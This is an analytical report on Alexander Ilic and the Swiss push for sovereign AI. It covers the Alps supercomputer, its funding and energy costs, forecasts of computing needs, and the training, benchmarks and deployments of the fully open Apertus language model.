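# Alexander Ilic's case for sovereign AI in Switzerland and Europe

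## Who Ilic is and what he means by sovereign AI

Alexander Ilic is a Swiss-German entrepreneur and researcher who runs the ETH AI Center, the central hub for artificial intelligence (AI) research at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. He believes that Switzerland must spend more on AI to remain competitive and will need many times its present computing power within ten years. The institutions he helps to lead also call for Switzerland to train its own open AI models on a public supercomputer, as an alternative to commercial models.

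This aim is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI models, and the computers that train and run them, under domestic or allied control. Such control is always a matter of degree. Sovereign AI rests on the wider idea of digital sovereignty, which is the ability of a state or region to decide how to run the digital systems it depends on, and to keep them running if a foreign supplier or government withdraws. Ilic has said little in public about either. Much of the case attributed to him is the position of ETH Zurich, its sister institute EPFL in Lausanne, or colleagues at the two.

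### His posts, and who runs and pays for the institutions

Ilic came to public research from business. He co-founded Dacuda, a computer-vision start-up (computer vision is software that interprets images), which the American augmented-reality company Magic Leap bought in 2017. According to *Alexander Ilic*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, he then headed Magic Leap Switzerland until August 2020 and built up research centres in Zurich, for computer vision and deep learning, and Lausanne, for photonics. He had therefore run Swiss research for a foreign owner for three and a half years when he moved to ETH. In SwissCore's *Swiss research excellence for trustworthy AI*, an interview from late 2020, he said that Switzerland ranks high in innovation yet produces almost no big technology companies, and that many AI students have job offers before they graduate.

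ETH Zurich opened the ETH AI Center in October 2020 with Ilic as executive director and Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, as chairman. The centre began with 29 professorships from seven departments, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020), a notice from ELLIS, the European research network that the centre was joining. In a job advertisement, the ETH AI Center (2026) reported more than 120 professors from all 16 departments. The centre awards fellowships, helps start-ups and runs joint projects with companies. Private donors and a charitable foundation, the Heidi Ras Stiftung, paid for the fellowships described in ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021). The ETH Foundation, which raises money for the university, still seeks donations for the centre (*Künstliche Intelligenz*).

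The sovereignty argument is tied more to a joint programme with EPFL than to the centre. In December 2023 the two universities launched the Swiss AI Initiative to build open AI models on Alps, the public supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which is part of ETH Zurich. The initiative has ten areas of work. Five aim at models for a particular field, such as health or climate, and five at general problems, including security and building large language models (AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language). A scientific steering committee appoints the heads of these areas, decides on resources and sets the direction. ETH and EPFL have equal voting power on it, and in 2026 each had three voting members, all professors. The initiative lists Ilic under its executive committee, not among the six voting members. His earlier title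 was "Coordination lead".

ETH and EPFL founded the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) to operate the programme. According to the ETH Board's announcement, *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, his counterpart at EPFL's AI Center, manage its operations as executive co-directors. Researchers from both universities sit in equal numbers on its supervisory, management and research bodies. Ilic manages and coordinates, while the professors on the steering committee decide how the programme uses its resources.

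Public support includes both money and computing time. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, granted the initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, or CHF 5 million a year. The two universities also contribute, and the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions industry partnerships and donations. Swisscom (2025), the majority state-owned telecoms company, describes itself as a strategic partner.

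The machine time is probably worth more than the cash. The programme started with over 10 million GPU hours (one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains AI models) and planned to distribute another 10 to 20 million through open calls in 2026. Even at one franc an hour, the 2026 hours would be worth two to four times the yearly grant. Alps has 10,752 of these chips, which could supply about 94 million GPU hours a year if they ran nonstop, so the calls would use about a tenth to a fifth of its capacity.

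### Where a country can depend on others

An AI system has several layers, and a country can control one without controlling the next. Chips are the hardest layer for Switzerland to control. Alps runs on hardware from the American company Nvidia, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that exempted 18 countries but gave Switzerland a quota. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*, CH++, a Swiss non-profit for science and technology, put the quota at around 16,500 top chips for 2025 to 2027 and said the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 per cent of them. That would have left about 6,600 for everybody else, including universities, which is fewer than Alps has today. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

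Alps would keep running under a quota of this kind, but the quota would affect CSCS later, when the chips age and it wants new ones. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, an associate director there, told Swissinfo that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. Even a country that owns its computer can therefore depend on a foreign government when it needs to replace it.

Data centres, electricity and staff are easier to keep in Switzerland, but expensive. Alps cost the country around CHF 100 million, according to Swissinfo's November 2025 article *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, and Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative together need about CHF 10 million more a year for management and energy. The Swiss Science Council, which independently advises the federal government on research policy, drew on interviews with organisations in Switzerland and abroad for its study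 *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* (2026). The study reports a view that Swiss natural resources are insufficient, or too expensive, for supercomputing on the largest international scale.

A company that offers an AI model only through its own servers can change it or cut a customer off. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and keep a working copy whatever its maker does later, even if the maker is foreign. Such a model can still reflect its maker's politics. The Chinese model DeepSeek, for example, refuses to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The maker may also keep the training data and code secret. Developers of a fully open model publish those too, as ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS did with Apertus, the language model they released in September 2025.

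Data raise two separate problems. The first is that developers choose the texts a model learns from, and Swisscom points out that earlier language models have contained little Swiss German or Romansh. The second concerns the material users enter, since an office that gives its documents to a foreign chatbot also sends them abroad.

Services sit on top of these layers, and recent events have shown that the Swiss depend on foreign providers for them. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 knocked out several websites, and the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces, Thomas Süssli, criticised the army's use of Microsoft on security grounds. Running a Swiss-built model on a foreign cloud would leave this dependence in place, so Swisscom offers Apertus on its own platform, which it markets as sovereign.

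Ilic's colleague Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI Center, told Swissinfo that control at every level is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". Ilic has said nothing in public that contradicts this.

### What Ilic has said

In Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence won’t replace humans*, an interview from when the ETH AI Center opened, Ilic said he wanted to show the public that AI supports people and does not replace them. He summed up the centre's aims as "trustworthy, inclusive and widely accessible", and by accessible he meant that small and medium-sized firms should have AI as well as large companies. When asked about military uses, he said that technology is not simply neutral, that its designers bear some responsibility, and that European values should influence how AI applications develop. The interview did not cover sovereignty, foreign suppliers or computing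 power.

Ilic came nearest to the later argument in the SwissCore interview, where he said that if Switzerland and Europe did not take the chance to shape AI by their own values, "then we have to accept what's happening". This is a stronger reason to take part in AI research than to own a supercomputer, since a country can also press its values on foreign products through law or public procurement. Sovereignty as defined above also depends on whether the systems keep running after a supplier leaves, which good values do not ensure.

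His themes changed little over the next several years. He joined a panel on the European AI ecosystem at a 2023 conference, according to DLD's *Alexander Ilic*. He contributed a statement that AI should be "accessible, trustworthy, and safe for everybody" for AI House Davos, a venue for AI discussions during the World Economic Forum of January 2024. Cyber Valley's *Join the global forum for AI progress at AI House Davos* names the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and G42, from Abu Dhabi, among the ETH AI Center's fellow organisers, so the center does not seem to have wanted to work without foreign partners. Two months later, on the podcast episode *The AI Takeover, in Switzerland & Abroad* (Swisspreneur, 2024), he discussed regulation, the Swiss supercomputer, and how AI companies can challenge giants such as Google without being very large. ENS-PSL's *Alexander Ilic* lists him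 on the programme of a congress on public AI in February 2025.

Ilic's one clear contribution to the sovereignty debate is in a November 2025 Swissinfo article, which quotes a single sentence from him estimating that Switzerland will probably need 20 to 100 times more computing power in the next ten years. The point about higher spending to remain competitive is the reporter's paraphrase, and the rest of the article's case for sovereignty comes from other people. Ilic appears to have made no other statement on the subject in English, German or French media in 2025 or 2026, though he may have said more in talks that have no transcript.

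Ilic has explicitly asked for more capacity at only one layer, computing power, and he has not said that the machines must be in Switzerland. A share in a European supercomputer or rented capacity would also provide more computing power, though rented capacity would do less for sovereignty. He has not called for Swiss chips, and the Swiss AI Initiative's website presents the Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer as an attraction. He has said nothing publicly about data and services beyond wanting wide access and European values.

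The evidence on home-built models comes from institutional statements rather than Ilic's own words. The announcement of SNAI, which Ilic co-directs, promised Switzerland's first national foundation model for languages, a large general model that others can adapt. The release for the launch of the Swiss AI Initiative, EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, had a section headed "Technological edge to protect Switzerland's digital sovereignty". In July 2026 the release for a new version of the model, EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5*, gave a "sovereign AI infrastructure" as the long-term goal. It quotes two of the project's three leaders but not Ilic. He very likely shares these aims, since he helps to manage the programme.

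### His stake in the outcome

Ilic leads institutions that would receive the money he asks for. Under present arrangements, much of any new federal spending on large-scale AI research would probably go to CSCS, the Swiss AI Initiative and SNAI. According to Swisspreneur, he has also invested in numerous Swiss start-ups, which would presumably benefit from a stronger domestic AI industry.

None of this shows that Ilic is wrong, and people who run a research programme on a supercomputer learn early when it is too small. But because of his interest, his claims should carry less weight where there is no other evidence. Outsiders can check whether researchers are short of computing power today, but they cannot yet check a forecast of 20 to 100 times more, and the article gives no calculation behind it. Salathé, who told Swissinfo that sovereignty would take "much bigger investments", is not an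 independent source either, because his centre is a partner in the same programme.

The Swiss Science Council is better placed to judge the need for more computing power, since it runs no supercomputer. It concluded that Swiss academia currently appears "suboptimally prepared" for computing-intensive research. This supports Ilic on the need, though the Council relied partly on interviews with universities, which also have an interest in getting more computers.

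The Swiss Science Council's findings are less favourable to Ilic on who should be in charge. The Council reports a perception that the Swiss AI Initiative benefits the ETH domain (the two federal institutes and their associated research institutes) more than the country as a whole. That perception has some basis in the initiative's rules, which require a team applying for a large grant of computing time to include at least one key participant from the ETH domain, according to the EPFL AI Center. The Council wants the federal government to appoint an independent board of experts to decide how the national computing infrastructure is designed, and wants CSCS governed in a way that ensures it serves researchers throughout Switzerland. It also recommends long-term funding for regional centres and mid-sized machines, so more public money for computing might not mean more for the bodies Ilic leads.

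## Public computing power and competitive research

In November 2025, Ilic told Swissinfo that "we will probably need 20 to 100 times more computing power" within ten years, his only public figure on the subject. He did not say whether he meant more chips or more calculations per second. That increase in calculations per second would be modest, because each generation of chips is faster than the last, but that many more chips would need more electricity than Switzerland could supply.

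### How much 20 to 100 times is

Alps, the starting point, has 10,752 Nvidia chips and should draw no more than about 10 megawatts of power. Both figures come from *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)*, a January 2025 slide deck by the centre's director, Thomas Schulthess, and his deputy, Joost VandeVondele. Twenty times as many chips would be about 215,000, and 100 times as many would be over a million.

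Computing power has to rise by about 35 per cent a year to grow 20-fold in ten years. The table compares Ilic's range with industry trends from *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilic's lower figure | 35% | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| Ilic's upper figure | 58% | 1.5 years | 100-fold |
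| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| Combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 150% | 9 months | about 9,500-fold |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 400% | 5.2 months | about 10 million-fold |

The ten-year figures in the last two rows only show scale, because money and electricity would run out long before then. At the present pace, the computing power behind the leading models grows 20-fold in under two years and 100-fold in under three, while Ilic allows ten years for such growth.

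Before Alps went online in 2024, CSCS announced that it would give Swiss scientists computing power otherwise available only to the world's biggest technology companies. That comparison is now out of date. Epoch AI measures data centres in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and each Alps chip counts as roughly one. In August 2024 the largest known AI data centre, a Google site, had 80,000, about seven times as many as Alps. By November 2026 the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million, about 140 times as many. A machine 100 times the size of Alps would be smaller in 2035 than Colossus 2 is today. Even in Europe, a commercial site at Sines in Portugal has had about three times the capacity of Alps since April 2026.

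Ilic's forecast makes sense as a guess at what Swiss researchers will need to do useful work some way behind the American companies, but not as a plan to catch up with them. It may even be too low for that work, though no one can say with much confidence. The organisations that the Swiss Science Council interviewed found future needs hard to predict, partly because better software may reduce them. The Council declined to recommend an exact design because none would still be relevant in five years.

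There is now better evidence of a shortage. In an interview with the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), Schulthess said that a new supercomputer normally reaches full load around the middle of its life, but Alps was full almost at once, mainly because of AI, and still is. However, researchers whose applications succeed in the centre's main programme pay nothing for computing time, and people usually take more of something when it is free. One foreign supercomputing centre warned the Council that free access lets some researchers waste capacity while others with good ideas go without.

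Most of that load comes from outside the Swiss AI Initiative, whose first 10 million GPU hours, spread over a single year, would keep only about 11 per cent of the chips busy. The machine also serves the national weather service and physicists who analyse data from CERN. CSCS can shift capacity between users, so Switzerland could give AI research several times more computing power without buying more hardware, though other sciences would lose that capacity.

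### What it would cost

Swissinfo's figure of CHF 10 million a year for running Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative looks too low. Schulthess and VandeVondele gave a 2025 electricity bill of CHF 20.7 million for 90 gigawatt hours, about what a 10-megawatt machine uses running all year.

The purchase price of Alps, around CHF 100 million, is also a poor guide to the price of its successor. CSCS ordered Alps in 2020, before the rush for AI chips, and the two directors estimated that it would otherwise have cost CHF 400 million. If that was the market price in early 2025, and if performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, a machine with 20 times the performance of Alps would cost roughly CHF 150 million in ten years, and one with 100 times the performance about CHF 740 million.

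These sums depend heavily on a trend that covers only three years. Epoch AI notes that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over. If performance per dollar improved by 25 per cent a year instead, the same two machines would cost about CHF 860 million and CHF 4.3 billion. The machine at Ilic's lower figure could therefore cost only one and a half times as much as the last purchase, or more than eight times as much.

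Singapore has set aside the equivalent of CHF 1.3 billion in public funds for AI projects, according to Swissinfo. This figure covers more than computers and models, so it is only loosely comparable with the CHF 120 million for Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative, but a gap would remain even after a large adjustment.

Marcel Salathé of EPFL, who also wants much larger investments, argues that public money would attract private money, as he says it did in Silicon Valley in the 1950s and 1960s. In November 2025 he complained that Switzerland was instead cutting research budgets through EP27, the federal government's savings package. The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the government's digital policy, told Swissinfo that sovereign technology needs continuing money for both infrastructure and the staff who maintain and update it. It doubted that Switzerland could sustain this funding in the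 long term.

The initiative's current grant ends in 2028, and the next federal funding period for research runs from 2029 to 2032. The Swiss Science Council began its study partly to assess whether Alps and the initiative should get public money in those years. It concluded that computing needs long-term funding at every level, because grants cover only short-term costs. In June 2026 it followed this with *Strategische Überlegungen des Schweizerischen Wissenschaftsrats SWR BFI-Botschaft 2029–2032*, its advice on the government's proposal for the period. That proposal is the obvious place for the increase that Ilic and Salathé want.

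### Electricity, and where the machines should stand

If chips became no more efficient, 20 times the computing power of Alps would need 200 megawatts, which would cost about CHF 410 million a year at the 2025 electricity price. A hundred times the computing power would need a gigawatt, which would cost about CHF 2.1 billion a year.

Chips are becoming more efficient, however. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware does about 40 per cent more work per unit of energy each year, which would be a 29-fold gain over ten years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) supports a lower figure for whole machines, 34 per cent a year, or about 19-fold over ten years. After a decade of such gains, a machine with 20 times the performance of Alps would need 7 to 11 megawatts, about as much as Alps uses now. A machine with 100 times the performance would need 35 to 54 megawatts, and its electricity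 would cost about CHF 70 million to 110 million a year.

In Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, Schulthess said that Switzerland will never run data centres of several hundred megawatts, as Microsoft and Google do. Even Ilic's upper figure stays well below that limit if he meant performance, but if he meant chips, his lower figure comes close to it and his upper one exceeds it. Performance is the more natural meaning of "computing power", so he and Schulthess probably disagree less than their statements suggest.

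The Swiss organisations the Science Council interviewed took a stricter view than Schulthess. They said Switzerland cannot expand its largest-scale supercomputing at all, because energy is too expensive and suppliers cannot deliver enough. A 50-megawatt site would exceed this limit, but replacing Alps with a machine that draws the same power would stay within it and might bring a 20-fold gain. The foreign centres in the study either had no trouble with energy or accepted high prices because their governments care about digital sovereignty, so the limit is partly a political choice.

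Schulthess would rather put the largest machines in northern Europe. Finland, Norway and Sweden have hydroelectric power far from their cities, with power lines that already supply mines and paper mills. His model for this is LUMI, a supercomputer of about 20 megawatts in a former Finnish paper factory. Switzerland belongs to the eleven-country consortium behind it, and Swiss researchers apply for time through CSCS. One Swiss astrophysics project won 22 million GPU hours on LUMI, more than twice the Swiss AI Initiative's first allocation on Alps.

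The weakness of this plan is that Swiss access to machines in Finland would depend on Switzerland's political relations with the European Union, even though the machines would still count as sovereign AI in the sense of allied control. Schulthess said that Switzerland could no longer play its full part in LUMI after it walked out of talks on a framework agreement with the EU, which controls LUMI's umbrella organisation. Switzerland is not among the six consortium countries that run the LUMI AI Factory, an EU-backed service for researchers and companies. Relations have since improved enough for the EU's supercomputing body to choose a Swiss project, which includes Alps, as an "antenna", or associated partner, of its AI factories.

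Some of the Council's interviewees proposed a larger version of the same idea. Switzerland and countries with more energy would jointly build a very large computing centre and train general language models there, and each country would adapt the models at home. The centre would resemble the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which should each have about 100,000 advanced processors, nine times as many as Alps.

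In the Netzwoche interview, Schulthess argued that a country can be digitally sovereign without being autonomous. On this view, Switzerland can hold a share in a Finnish machine and use Nvidia chips in Lugano and still be sovereign, as long as it has a say in how the machines run and can keep working if a partner leaves. Salathé's position is compatible with this because he asks for far more money but says that controlling the whole supply chain is impossible. Ilic has not said where he would put the machines.

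In June 2026, an AI supercomputer separate from the national one opened in Arlesheim, near Basel, so that companies, research institutions and public authorities can run demanding AI applications without sending data abroad, according to Netzwoche's *AI-Supercomputer im Baselbiet nimmt Betrieb auf* (2026). Facilities like this can meet part of the demand for sovereign services, so research is the better argument for a much larger public machine.

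### What researchers need large machines for

In the CSCS announcement of the Swiss AI Initiative, Christian Wolfrum, ETH's vice president for research, said that science must lead in AI and not leave the field to a few multinationals. He said that only this could guarantee independent research and Switzerland's digital sovereignty. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

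Researchers need a supercomputer to answer some questions about AI models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test how it behaves. But to find out how the choice of training texts shaped that behaviour, a researcher has to train several models that differ only in their texts, and training even one large model can occupy much of a supercomputer for months. A university without a supercomputer has to rely on what companies say about how their methods work, or study small models and hope that the results also apply to large ones.

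Other sciences have similar needs. In ITPro's *Swiss supercomputer Alps comes online, aimed at complex AI development*, Andreas Krause, the ETH AI Center's chairman, said that Alps makes it possible to train complex models for medicine and climate research. One climate-modelling team, which won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing in 2024, ran its software on 7,744 of Alps's chips at once, or 72 per cent of the machine. Schulthess also reports that the Swiss and other European weather services quickly built AI forecasting products, with surprising gains in accuracy.

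But most researchers do not work at this scale. In Netzwoche's *Wie die Schweiz ihre KI-Infrastruktur besser koordinieren kann* (2026), Sabine Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council, distinguishes research on AI from research with AI. People who develop new models may need enormous capacity, while a biologist or historian who uses AI as a tool can usually start with less. She thinks Swiss infrastructure is too fragmented and poorly coordinated. Her criticism is harder to dismiss as envy because she is also a dean at EPFL, one of the two universities that gain most from the present arrangement.

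According to the Council's study, based on interviews with 13 Swiss organisations and four foreign supercomputing centres, Switzerland lacks a national mid-sized system open to all academic researchers on equal terms. Many universities have their own machines, but these are not connected and some are very limited. Several organisations already benefit from CSCS, but others find it very difficult to get computing time there. Even a machine 20 times as powerful as Alps would do little for those others if the access rules stayed the same.

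The perception that the Swiss AI Initiative mainly serves the ETH domain matters for Ilic's argument because he speaks of what "we" will need. If "we" means Switzerland, the other universities have to be able to use what the country buys. Some of the foreign centres advised separating CSCS from ETH Zurich. The ETH domain's own, milder plan would move CSCS and the Swiss Data Science Center into a new digital unit but keep both inside the domain.

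### Would more computing power keep graduates?

In 2020 Ilic said that many AI students had job offers before they graduated. In 2026 Krause told the newspaper NZZ that a large share of the ETH AI Center's graduates move to big technology companies, which he called a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), which relays the NZZ report, adds that there are no exact figures on how many make this move.

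Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. Some graduates join these Swiss branches, while others go to the United States. A graduate at Google in Zurich still pays Swiss taxes and could later join a Swiss company or return to ETH. Switzerland still loses some sovereignty because a foreign company directs the work, but it loses less than when a graduate moves abroad because the skill stays in the country.

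The ETH AI Center also takes money from Google, which competes with Swiss employers for the centre's graduates. Google donated CHF 500,000 to the centre in 2026, a tenth of the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly grant. It also gave three doctoral researchers at ETH money and mentors, and it recruits through a student association. The donation may not have influenced anyone, and students benefit from mentors and internships.

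More computing power would remove one reason for experts to leave. According to the Science Council, some AI experts work partly for industry because companies provide enough computing resources without question, while access at universities is often complicated and insufficient. The foreign centres also found that first-rate facilities attract specialists and help keep them.

Yet those same centres still lose people to industry. The Swiss organisations blamed uncompetitive salaries and insecure academic jobs, which a larger computer would not change. Krause was also speaking two years after Alps, one of the most powerful public machines in the world, went online. This is weak evidence that computing power does not keep researchers, since even more might have left without Alps. But a university cannot expect to match the computing power of companies whose machines are 140 times larger and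 growing faster than anything Ilic has proposed.

It can offer other things, such as freedom to publish and to work on problems that no company would pay for. The Council's interviewees suggested better training and a proper career path for people who combine research with the practical work of running AI projects. These would cost little compared with a supercomputer, and any new machine would need such people to run it.

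## Home-built open models

Imanol Schlag, one of the three project leaders of Apertus, told Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, that the model took about 6 million GPU hours to train, and perhaps 10 million with all the experiments. They value this computing time at $36 million to $100 million at commercial prices. The public paid much less. Ten million hours is about a tenth of what the Alps supercomputer can supply in a year, and a tenth of its yearly cost, counting electricity and a fifth of the purchase price, is around CHF 4 million. That excludes salaries for the roughly 20 people who worked mainly on the model for six months and some 80 others who gave it part of their time.

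That is still a lot to spend on something other developers give away. Meta, Google and Alibaba all publish open-weight models, and the programme could have adapted one of them with far less computing. Singapore's SEA-LION project first trained its own small models for Southeast Asian languages, then mostly switched to adapting models from Google and Alibaba by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples.

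Ilic has not publicly explained why the Swiss programme trains its models from scratch, although both technical reports on Apertus list him as an adviser. His only known public comment on the model, in Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*, is "We want to create an entire ecosystem around Apertus". The arguments for training from scratch come from the people who did it and from their colleagues.

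### What needs a home-built model

A third option is an open model built without Swiss involvement. A Swiss office can already inspect the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, because they are fully open.

| What a user or country gets | Foreign open-weight model | Foreign fully open model | Fully open model trained at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stay on its own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
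| Nobody can withdraw the copy it runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It can adapt the model to its own tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It can inspect the training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| The training data follow its own legal rules | Hard to check | Depends on the maker | Its own choice |
| It decides what the next version learns | No | No | Yes |
| Its own people have trained a large model | No | No | Yes |

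Any model an office can download gives it most of what it wants from sovereign AI. Building a model domestically also develops skills and gives control over later versions and the rules for the data.

Skills may be the best of these reasons. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) for which Andreas Krause was the expert, points out that few students work on a modern AI model during their studies. Thilo Stadelmann, a professor at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, told Swissinfo that Apertus lets thousands of engineers in Switzerland learn how to build such models. They could also learn much of this from OLMo's published code, but some lessons come only with practice. When the Apertus team began work on version 1.5, it found that doubling the larger model's learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) gave better results,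 so the original rate had probably been too low.

### How the team built it

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, using up to 4,096 of Alps's chips. About 40 per cent of the text is not in English. It covers 1,811 languages in roughly the proportions found on the web, so it contains very little of most of them. The team tested the models in 94 languages.

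Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers to stay out. Developers who respect these files usually apply the rules in force when somebody copied the page. The Swiss team instead checked the January 2025 files of the largest sites in its data and, where a site had since opted out, deleted all its pages going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest. The team treated sites without a robots.txt file as allowing crawlers.

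The team handled personal data more crudely, with software that replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers but would let names and street addresses through. To stop the model from reciting its sources, the team left about 2 per cent of the tokens out of the training signal, so that the model never learned a whole passage word for word. They tested this by planting extracts from out-of-copyright books in the data up to 128 times and found that it strongly suppressed recitation.

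Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that goes as far with opt-outs. The SATW article calls Apertus the only large language model fully compatible with the EU's AI Act, but no court or regulator has confirmed this. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), AIAL, an Irish research lab for AI accountability, gave the public summary of version 1.5's training data 87 out of 100 for transparency. That is a good score for the summary, but it does not show whether the training was lawful. The Swiss AI Initiative has become more careful in how it describes Apertus. Its project website advertised the model as "Compliant at Scale" in June 2026, but by November the heading was "Responsible at Scale".

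The team also wrote a charter of eleven principles for the model's behaviour, based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, about 97 per cent of those who took a side agreed with the principles, though principles such as giving clear answers and preventing harm are broad enough that few people would object. To train Apertus to follow the charter on controversial topics, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers against the charter, and rewarded Apertus for the better ones.

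So although Apertus was trained from scratch in Lugano, some of its behaviour comes from a foreign model. Version 1.5 relies on a newer Qwen model in the same way. According to the technical report on version 1.5, the team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. This made it follow the charter more closely but lowered its performance in mathematics by roughly 3 per cent, so the team kept Qwen. Any political slant in Qwen could therefore pass into Apertus, and nobody outside Alibaba can check the data Qwen was trained on.

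### How good it is

The table gives results from Hernández-Cano and colleagues for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.0, after it was trained to answer questions. OLMo 2 is fully open, while Llama 3.3 (from Meta) and Qwen2.5 (from Alibaba) are open-weight. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
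| General knowledge in 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Apertus beat OLMo 2, the best fully open rival, on the multilingual and Swiss questions but lost to it on the others, even though OLMo 2 has less than half as many parameters. Both open-weight models beat Apertus on every test here, including the Apertus team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland. This weakens the argument that a home-built model is needed because foreign ones know too little about the country.

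The team attributes the weakness in mathematics and coding partly to a training method it had not yet used, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which runs SEA-LION, told Swissinfo that full openness is itself a disadvantage, because a developer has to leave out some data. The opt-outs removed only a small share of the text, so the lost volume probably explains little of the gap, although the missing pages may be better than average. Commercial developers can also buy licensed material that a fully open project could not publish.

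Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) dates to 24 July, added the missing method. The team trained the existing models further, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. Both can now take in images and audio and handle texts four times as long, and users can switch on a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. This mode raises the small model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The team gave the large model only half the intended training to free computing time for the next Apertus, which is better evidence of a computing shortage than Ilic's forecast.

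On language-understanding tests taken before the final training for chat, the small model averages 66.6 per cent, against 61.9 for the similar-sized OLMo 3 and 69.6 for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5. The finished small model follows instructions better than every model the team compared it with. The large model remains well behind open-weight models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The Ticino company Artificialy, which builds products on Apertus, also finds it weaker at tasks that take several independent steps.

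The gap to proprietary models is wider. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, runs a search assistant for questions about the city and has tested it with both Apertus and OpenAI models. On one of Liip's quality measures, Apertus rose from 40 to 59 per cent with version 1.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's score rose from 70 to 87 per cent as Liip moved from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6 Luna, which is not OpenAI's strongest model. The gap therefore narrowed only from 30 points to 28. Schlag says that Apertus does not aim to compete with frontier models.

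### Who uses it

Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, counted more than four million downloads by September 2026, at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred derived models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can download a model many times and never use it. One of the derived models comes from Singapore's SEA-LION, so Singapore now gets some of the benefits of training from scratch, which it had given up, from Switzerland's work.

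The best-documented use of Apertus is in the canton of Ticino. Its staff translate confidential papers between Italian, German, Ukrainian and other languages, and until now had to remove names by hand before using an online service. The company Artificialy fine-tuned the small Apertus model for them. It runs in the canton's own data centre, and about 100 employees are the first to test it. In Artificialy's tests, the model scored 90 per cent before fine-tuning and 94 per cent after, while Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4 per cent, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The comparison is unfair to Llama Scout, because nobody seems to have fine-tuned it for the same job.

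Artificialy's tool previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral that can also run locally, so Ticino could have kept its documents in the building without Apertus. Rudi Belotti, who heads user support at the canton's computer centre, gave the published training data as an important reason for the change, and said that a public administration should use ethical software. Ticino is an example of a customer choosing full openness, for a task where the model is good enough that the choice had no downside.

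Swisscom sells business customers access to Apertus. In September 2026, Proton, the Swiss privacy company, added Apertus 1.5 to the models users can pick in its assistant Lumo. Users can choose to send anonymous feedback to the researchers, who had never received any from everyday use. Schlag called this "a game changer" (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, said people will not use a European model unless it is competitive.

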